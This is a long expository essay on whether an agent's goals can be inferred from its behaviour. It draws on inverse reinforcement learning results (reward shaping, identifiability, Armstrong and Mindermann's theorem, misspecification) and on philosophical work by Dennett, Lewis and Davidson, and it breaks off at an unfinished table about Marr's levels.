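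From B, the walk to C is worth 1 under the original rewards and 0.5 under the shaped ones. But everything else the agent could do from B is also worth 0.5 less. Stepping right beats staying put by 0.1 in both cases, and beats turning back by 0.19. This works for any potential. When we add up the shaping terms along a path, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, except for that of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. (The potential of C has to be 0 because the walk ends there and nothing later would cancel it.)

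So the agent behaves just as it did before, but it now seems to value B for its own sake. Someone watching it can't tell whether it passes through B only to get to C, or values reaching B about as much as going on to C. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who were looking for a safe way to give learning machines extra rewards as hints, proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from behaviour what is an end and what is only a means.

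### What noise reveals

A perfectly rational agent shows only which action it thinks best. If it always steps right, stepping right could be slightly or vastly better than staying put. An agent that makes occasional mistakes is more informative, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the noisy model that Baker and colleagues used, an agent with β = 2 that takes one action 88% of the time and another 12% of the time must value the first action one unit more than the second.

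Noise also lets an observer rule out the possibility that the agent wants nothing. If all rewards are equal, a noisy agent chooses at random, so any consistent pattern in its behaviour shows that the rewards are not all equal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point against researchers who use the case of equal rewards to argue that inferring rewards from behaviour is always hopeless.

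Shaping remains, however. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits a noisy agent's policy:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, v(s) is the total value it expects from state s onwards, and E[v(s')] is the average of v over the states it might reach next. An observer can choose any function v, and for each choice exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v.

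The mouse's board has nine squares with four moves on each, if we ignore the edges and the end of the game, which makes 36 unknown rewards. The four probabilities on a square must add up to 1, so the observer learns three independent numbers per square, or 27 in all. That leaves nine unknowns, one value of v for each square.

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere. The reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, divided by β. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimate, and it fits the behaviour perfectly. Under this reward, the mouse has no interest in cheese and likes stepping right and then up. We chose the reward to fit the behaviour, as in Dennett's example of a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is.

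For a fixed environment, discount factor and amount of noise, two reward functions give a noisy agent the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping leaves the policy unchanged, and credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that no other change to the reward does.

In these theorems the agent allows for its own future noise when it plans. Economists and computer scientists explain this noise differently. Economists assume that each option carries a small random payoff, perhaps from a passing mood, that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang shows that, with suitable assumptions about the random payoffs, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so an observer couldn't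 tell which kind of agent it was watching, no matter how many choices it saw.

A larger sample doesn't resolve ambiguities of this sort. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A hundred times as many demonstrations should therefore make the typical error about ten times smaller. But their measure of error ignores differences in reward that don't affect behaviour.

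For some purposes this hardly matters. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Recommending a good route requires a reward function that ranks the routes correctly, and many incorrect reward functions do that.

### Adding an assumption

Economists usually remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. They then work out the other rewards from this "anchor". In the corridor, we might assume that staying put is always worth nothing. The shaped rewards violate this assumption because staying at B is worth −0.05, so we can rule them out and recover the original rewards.

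Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since any noisy policy is compatible with it. Rawat and Rust think it is far from innocuous. If the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit the behaviour perfectly. These views are compatible. Rawat and Rust are right to worry because the anchor fits any behaviour, so no behaviour could show it to be mistaken. If the agent enjoys resting at B, an observer who assumes otherwise will never find out from watching it in this corridor.

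Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments. The study assumes that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, which seems reasonable.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

An observer who can watch the agent in a second environment may not need an anchor. Suppose a wall blocks the corridor between A and B. If the agent wants only to enter C, it has nothing to gain by pushing against the wall. But if it gets 0.45 for *stepping right at A*, it will push forever, for a discounted total of 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5. The two reward functions, which were indistinguishable in the open corridor, now produce different behaviour.

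Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two noisy agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in environments that respond differently to their actions, an observer can usually recover the rewards up to an added constant. The differences must be large enough to separate present rewards from future ones. If they are only just large enough, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds results for three environments and for pairs of agents that differ only in their discount factors.

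This result is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping is undetectable in every environment, because the two papers make different assumptions about what rewards can depend on. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so the agent still gets 0.45 for stepping right at A after we build the wall. In the 1999 paper, the reward may also depend on where the agent ends up. An agent that gets 0.45 for *arriving at B* gets nothing for pushing against the wall, and it will behave like the agent that only wants C no matter how we rebuild the corridor. So moving the walls shows an observer whether the reward is shaped only if the observer already assumes that rewards can't depend on where an action leads.

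A change in patience can distinguish even these two agents. If γ falls to 0, so that only the next step counts, the agent that wants C has no reason to leave A, since C is two steps away. The agent that gets 0.45 for arriving at B will still go there. In practice, it may be hard to find two agents who want exactly the same things but differ in patience. The theorem also assumes we know how patient each one is, which may be even harder to find out.

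### Experiments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They also assume that rewards depend only on which state the agent is in, which excludes the kind of shaping used in the corridor, where the reward at B would be 0.45 for an agent arriving from A and −0.05 for one already at B.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. The observer moves the walls and watches again. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, it values y too, and the distances show roughly how much it values y compared with x.

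For an observer who can make any action lead anywhere, they describe a procedure that recovers all the rewards to any desired accuracy:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in one member of a pair or switch to the other. Its choices show which member it prefers. Keep the winners, pair them up and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
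2. In each remaining state, let the agent either stay there for good or accept a gamble that will put it permanently in the best state or the worst one. Vary the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of the worst state is 0.3, then its present state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because the observer can test all the pairs at once, and later all the gambles. With 100 states, seven experiments are enough to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to determine the odds to within 0.01. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used such gambles in the 1940s to put utility on a numerical scale.

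A real experimenter can't teleport a mouse, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many ways of estimating the rewards from a single maze, and even the best gave an error of more than 5 on at least one square. They had more success with a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

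This variety is still needed when the agent cooperates. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models a person who knows the reward working alongside a machine that doesn't. The person can act in ways that make the reward clear. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which develops Amin and Singh's approach, notes that the ambiguity remains when the person and the machine share only one task.

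### Beliefs and desires

So far the observer has known what the agent expects its actions to do. If the observer doesn't know this, different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour, as with Dennett's mouse, and we can now quantify this.

A woman takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it has a utility of −1 for her, and it keeps her completely dry. She may think the chance of rain is 0.2 and give getting wet a utility of −10, or she may think the chance is 0.5 and give getting wet a utility of −4. Either way, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −2, so she takes it, and her choice doesn't reveal which pair of numbers is right. Her lapses don't reveal it either, because if she is noisy with β = 2, she will take the umbrella on 88% of such mornings under both pairs.

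The observer could offer her a bet in which she wins 2 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.2, the bet is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 to her, and she should refuse. If she thinks it is 0.5, the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and she should accept.

But this works only if money is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and every gain or loss matters to her 0.4 times as much as usual when it rains and 1.6 times as much when it is dry. The bet is now worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 × 1.6 = −0.4, the same as for someone who thinks the chance is 0.2. Getting wet is a loss of 10 × 0.4 = 4, and the umbrella is still a nuisance of 1 on average. No other bet on the weather would distinguish her from that person, because their choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by values, and these products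 are the same for both.

Decision theorists call this *state-dependent utility*. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) showed how to derive both a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices. It avoided the problem by assuming that an outcome is equally good in every state of the world. Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage. He imagined a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man might prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks it unlikely, because money would mean little to him without her.

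Sequential problems leave even more room for such exchanges. The mouse's policy gives the observer 27 independent numbers, but its beliefs about where each of four moves leads from each of nine squares could involve 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. Rawat and Rust conclude that, without further assumptions, behaviour doesn't determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is a stronger version of Dennett's rule of crediting an agent with the relevant truths its experience has made available.

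When the assumption is wrong, it causes errors in the estimated desires. A driver who never uses a certain bridge may dislike it, or may wrongly believe that it is always congested. Gaps or errors in the observer's information cause similar problems. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that the reward estimated by a flexible model may reflect unavailable routes or errors in the journey records. The driver would then appear to dislike a bridge that was in fact closed.

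If the observer is confident about the agent's reward, they can instead infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which researchers infer what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they also restrict the form that the beliefs can take. The assumption about reward is about as safe as an assumption about someone's goals can be. Still, if a server avoids one side of the court because he hates to look foolish there, the researchers will infer that he underestimates his chances on that side.

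## What can be recovered if the agent may be irrational?

The methods described so far work for an agent that is rational, or that errs at random and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But many human mistakes aren't random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that people choose rationally, with a little noise, will conclude that this person prefers to smoke. To do better, the observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into actions, from behaviour alone.

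### Chocolate and fruit

Suppose Nina takes the chocolate whenever someone offers her a choice of chocolate or fruit. She may like chocolate better and choose what she likes. She may like fruit better but always choose what she likes less. Or she may have no preference and take chocolate out of habit.

| Explanation | Reward for chocolate | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational chocolate lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward |
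| Perverse fruit lover | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks chocolate, whatever the rewards are |

All three predict the same choice every time, so watching Nina choose desserts can't tell us which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy regardless of the reward function, as the creature of habit's planner does. Nina could love fruit, hate all food, or want above all to stand on her head, and this planner would still have her take the chocolate.

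An agent's goals are much more ambiguous if it may be irrational than if it is rational. For a rational agent, shaping leaves a family of related reward functions, which an observer can often narrow by watching the agent in other environments. That doesn't help if the agent may be acting from habit, because it can have a different habit in every environment.

It also makes it hard to act on Nina's behalf. Suppose a host has to choose her dessert and knows only that each option is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If he gives her chocolate, she may get −1 when she could have had 1, a loss of 2. If he tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1, and he can't guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to extend this to other environments. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half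 the worst possible.

They compare their result to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. The perverse fruit lover seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule her out.

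Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any planner and reward function that together produce Nina's policy. A program that describes both becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
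2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the three explanations if we add a few lines. For the rational chocolate lover, these lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and tell the planner to pick the highest reward.
3. So all three explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest possible pair.

If the shortest program for everything Nina would ever do is a million bits long and the extra lines add 200 bits, each of the three explanations is at most 1,000,200 bits long.

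Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. The term fits even the rational chocolate lover, which is what most of us would guess about Nina, because the pair has to cover her whole life and treats everything she does as exactly what she wants. It implies that she wants to hunt for her glasses when they are on her nose, and to lose her queen when she blunders it away at chess.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. Suppose Nina really wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it, apart from a weakness for chocolate. If we put a minus sign in front of her reward function, and another in front of the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, her behaviour stays the same. Nina is now described as wanting to be ill and being fairly bad at it. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

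Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the creature of habit, because acting from habit takes no longer than following the policy. We could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a Nina who is a creature of habit in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

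### What is proved and what is conjectured

These results depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the correct account of Nina and every other account takes pages. The lengths of programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions therefore apply to languages in which the extra steps, such as picking the highest number from a list, are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Someone who chose a language because it made the correct account short would already have to know that account.

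Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that a reversed pair is about as long as the original. They conjecture that a sensible account of a person, one that fits our judgements about what counts as a mistake, is much longer than the minimum, and they give three arguments for this.

First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to state the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that often leads people to violate a standard axiom of decision theory, their subjects disagreed about the rational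 answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So any account of Nina would contain information about whoever judged her, as well as the information in her policy. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

I put more weight on the second argument than on the other two, because complicated biases already affect the policy and so lengthen every account.

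The conjecture could still be false. If Nina's brain contains something like a reward function and a planner that acts on it, the shortest description of her behaviour may be a description of those two parts. A sensible account would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but so would the reversed account, so we still couldn't identify the sensible one by its length.

### Predicting people and helping them

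The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described much the same difficulty in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

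The table is enough for an observer who wants only to predict or imitate the person. An observer who wants to do better than the person at getting what the person wants must also decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. He adds that the best principled answer to what the human brain is optimising may be something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean when they say what they want.

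He accepts that goal inference works in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

Economists similarly distinguish between fitting people's choices and measuring their welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward function learned from people's choices between pairs of options can produce useful behaviour even if it doesn't measure how well off those people are.

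### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that goal inference needs *normative assumptions* about what is rational or worth wanting, which observation cannot supply. They think people already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when someone is being foolish, even though the theorem applies to human observers too.

Even a weak assumption can exclude a lot. Suppose Nina does better by her own standards than she would by choosing at random. This rules out the perverse fruit lover and the creature of habit, who can't do better than chance because all outcomes are equally good for her. But we still can't tell which of Nina's choices, if any, are mistakes. She may be perfectly rational, or she may want to eat less chocolate and fail at that but succeed at most other things.

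Could an observer avoid such assumptions by looking inside the agent? Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases.

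If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call when it is below one half. Either finding would settle the matter, but only if we knew that the quantity was her estimate of her chance of winning. So the observer needs an assumption about what her inner states mean. That may be easier to defend than an assumption about how rational she is, but behaviour alone doesn't supply it either.

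### Charity and humanity

Philosophers in the 1970s discussed a closely related problem called *radical interpretation*. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what inside him, and who has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The interpreter knows more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows only the policy, but Lewis thought the interpreter would still need principles to infer Karl's mind from the physical facts.

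The best known is the *principle of charity*, which in Donald Davidson's version requires interpreters to assume that a speaker is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs. Lewis sets out six principles, two of which connect the physical facts about Karl to his beliefs and desires. *Rationalisation* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to make sense of his behaviour. Lewis's own principle of charity requires them to be the ones we would have in Karl's place, assuming that he and we learn from evidence in the same way and share basic values. Under Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity* (1973), we likewise attribute to other people the attitudes we would have in their circumstances, even if those attitudes are mistaken.

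Each of these gets past the theorem by ruling out some planners or reward functions in advance:

- Rationalisation excludes the perverse fruit lover and the creature of habit. By itself, though, it is quite happy with a Nina who wants to hunt for the glasses on her nose.
- Davidson's charity allows for occasional mistakes but doesn't say which actions they are.
- Lewis's charity counts against a desire to hunt for glasses, since we wouldn't have one in her place. It can therefore conflict with rationalisation, and the interpreter has to decide which should give way.
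- Humanity handles the glasses best. We too would search if we had forgotten where they were, so we attribute an ordinary desire and a false belief.

The principle of humanity is only as reliable as the interpreter's judgment of what they would think and want in the other person's place, and it may fail badly for minds unlike ours.

Davidson and Lewis could reply that these principles aren't extra assumptions, because they are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If Nina reliably chooses chocolate in every circumstance, it is hard to see what could make it true that she likes it less. This seems to me a good reply in the case of the perverse fruit lover. It helps less with the smoker, because the concept of desire allows for both people who smoke because they want to and people who smoke although they want to stop.

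Some philosophers reject charity altogether. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, sceptical doubts about the external world couldn't arise, which he finds absurd. He would begin with what a person perceives and attribute beliefs afterwards. This method might explain why Nina believes there is chocolate on the table, but it doesn't tell us whether she wants it.

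In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says he had put the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't the only one of his kind. Comparing Karl with other people can show that he is unusual. But the theorem applies just as well to a whole population, so the comparison still needs some assumption about what people typically want.

### Learning the biases from data

Another approach is to describe several ways of being irrational and use the data to choose among them. Evans and colleagues do this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) times its full value. If k is 1, then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31 = 3.2 and 110/32 = 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth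 day comes it takes the $100 instead.

In one example, an agent walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If it had wanted a doughnut all along, it should have gone to an identical shop closer to where it started. If it had stuck to its preference for the café, it should have walked on. The program infers that either the agent's choices are very noisy or it preferred the café and gave in to temptation. More self-aware agents foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it.

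They then showed the program and 50 people three journeys, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. The margin of error for the human result was 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. Still, it shows that many people don't simply assume an agent prefers whatever it chooses most often.

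The theorem does not apply to this method because the program includes only agents that pursue their goals with certain flaws. It models noise as inverse planning does, with a parameter that plays the role of β and is never negative. If the parameter could be negative, we could reverse its sign and the sign of every utility without changing any prediction, and the perverse fruit lover would again be a possible explanation. Evans and colleagues make a normative assumption by ruling this out, though it is hardly controversial.

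Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer an agent's goals without a list of possible biases. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and adjusted the reward functions until the network's output matched the observed behaviour. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this isn't enough by itself, because the agent could be working against its own reward function in all of them. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward function in some tasks or that the agent is close to rational.

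Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of simulated agent, some rational and others short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The agents moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. To score each method, they computed an optimal plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum possible true reward that plan earned.

| What the observer assumes | Average share of possible reward |
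|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The reward function is known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to rational (the network starts as a rational planner) | 86.4% |
| Neither (the network starts from scratch) | 2.6% |

The network that started from scratch nevertheless predicted better. When Shah and colleagues kept the rewards but moved the walls, it predicted 72% of a rational agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started as a rational planner. This is close to what we would expect from the theorem. The network and its reward function fitted the behaviour together, but the reward function was useless without that network.

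Learning the planner also reduced the reward earned. For rational agents, an exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, a practical method would need to combine learning with some knowledge of human biases.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of human irrationality, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one misleads the observer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with different biases and varied what the observer assumed about them. Treating a biased agent as noisily rational was sometimes worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may head for a small reward because it can't see a large one further off, and the observer will conclude that the small one is nearly as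 good. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better.

They also found that biased agents can reveal more than rational ones if the observer understands the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions they tried, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her. Watching her gave the observer about half the information needed to identify her reward function.

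*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows mathematically which errors the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none. One that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best policy if the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one. The smoker who wants to quit but smokes most days violates this condition. The observer can recover how the agent ranks *all* policies only if the model is right about everything except possibly the amount of noise.

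The discount factor and the effects of actions cause the most trouble, because the standard models guarantee the right answer only if the observer has both exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a small error in either can do a great deal of harm, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would do little. Their measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

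The corridor from the discussion of shaping shows how this can happen. The agent wants only to enter C, which gives it a reward of 1. A second reward function also adds 90 for arriving at B from A, and subtracts 10 for each step the agent stays at B and 100 for leaving B. With γ = 0.9 these changes are pure shaping, so an observer who believes that γ is 0.9 can't rule out the second function. If γ is really 0.89, the changes no longer cancel. Under the second function, going from A to B and staying there forever is then worth 9.1, while walking on to C is worth only 1.9. Anyone who used this function to act for the agent would take it to B and keep it there.

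Small errors about the policy can be just as serious. If a noisy agent with β = 1 prefers one option by 0.01, it chooses that option 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if it has the opposite preference. An observer whose estimate of this frequency is off by half a percentage point can therefore get the preference backwards.

These are worst cases. An observer who favoured simple reward functions would be unlikely to propose the one with 90 and −100 in it. The distance also ignores the size of rewards, so reversing a barely noticeable preference counts as a total error. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of these failures, as long as the true one is not excluded. Their theorems show that an observer with a slightly wrong model has no guarantee, but they don't show how often such an observer goes wrong in practice.

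*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends this work by dropping the assumption that the agent already knows how to get what it wants. It studies "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall from the best they could have done shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can find out which action such a learner prefers in each state, but not how it ranks the others, because the learner need not try them in any informative pattern. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can recover much more, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But an agent that is still learning isn't perfectly noisy-rational, because that would require knowing the exact value of every action.

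## Does having a goal depend on who is looking?

Nina always takes the chocolate, and nothing in her behaviour shows whether she likes it, would rather have fruit, or acts from habit. There may still be a fact about what she wants, even if watching her can't reveal it, or there may be no such fact apart from how someone describes her. The theorems about inferring goals are compatible with either view, because they concern what behaviour can show, not what it is to have a goal.

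In *True Believers*, Dennett compares the two views. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, and observers make educated guesses about a fact inside the person. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, where people naturally reply that it depends what you're interested in. Dennett accepts part of each view. He thinks people really do have beliefs and desires, but that an observer can detect them only by taking the intentional stance and confirm them only by checking how well its predictions turn out.

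### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this position. Suppose that Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need to credit us with beliefs and desires, just as an engineer does not need to credit a thermostat with them. It then seems that we have beliefs and desires only relative to observers who need those concepts to predict what we do.

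Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could correctly predict every physical detail, including how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would also have been orders for 500 shares and would have had the same effect on the market.

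He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and her side of the conversation makes it clear that the caller will be back in less than an hour with a dinner guest from work. She asks the caller to bring some wine. The human overhears this and predicts that a car will soon stop outside carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the road. The Martian can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

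Dennett notices a flaw in this story. A Martian who enters a contest already thinks his opponent has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett concludes that beings who communicate and make predictions must take the intentional stance at least towards themselves, so the Martians would have the concepts they need and have merely failed to apply them to us.

This reply shows that the regularity doesn't come from our ignorance of physics. But it doesn't fully answer an objection described in *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*. Dennett refuses to count a lectern as a believer because taking the intentional stance towards it doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't predict anyway. By that test, people wouldn't count as believers for the Martians either. So he needs a test that doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

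Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to define a real pattern. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone can find that description. For example, a picture might be a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white to make five black bars. Someone could transmit the picture by listing every dot, using 900 bits, or by stating the rule and listing any exceptions. If nine dots break the rule, and identifying each one takes 10 bits, the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule adds a little more. If chance decided the colour of every dot, about half would be exceptions and the rule would save nothing.

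On this test, our goals are real if they allow a shorter description of what we do than a list of our movements, even though a Martian could use the list instead. The lectern fails the test because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description of what it wants.

### When two patterns fit

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his rule takes much more work. Brown says that his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that his own rule is making him just as rich.

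Brown and Jones then apply the same approach to a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, and they have predicted her behaviour equally well, but Brown now predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, much as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

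Dennett's relaxed attitude to this example is hard to share. He grants that details of what was happening in Ella just before she acted would have favoured Brown, and that someone who looked closely enough might have found signs earlier. He answers that looking at such details means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. But anyone who cared about Ella would have good reason to do that. The example supports the narrower claim that two accounts can be equally good *as intentional descriptions* and still disagree about something important.

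Dennett places his view in the middle of a range of positions:

- Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, rather like sentences in an inner language.
- Donald Davidson thinks they are real, and that two equally good interpretations of a person are like two temperature scales.
- Dennett agrees that they are real patterns, but allows rival patterns that conflict.
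- Richard Rorty thinks the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
- Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which we will stop believing in beliefs.

Dennett objects to Rorty that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

### Levels of description

Another of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are on, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the future of the grid perfectly.

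One arrangement of five cells, the "glider", reappears after four steps one square further along a diagonal. The cells only switch on and off, but an observer can see the glider as a moving object and predict where it will go without checking each cell. This is less reliable than checking every cell, because stray cells may destroy the glider. In principle, gliders and other arrangements could form a computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict what it would do by looking for the best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

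The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. Searle (1990) discusses them critically in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, and his description of a computer that multiplies 6 by 8 illustrates them well.

| Level | Question | Answer for this computer |
|---|---|---|
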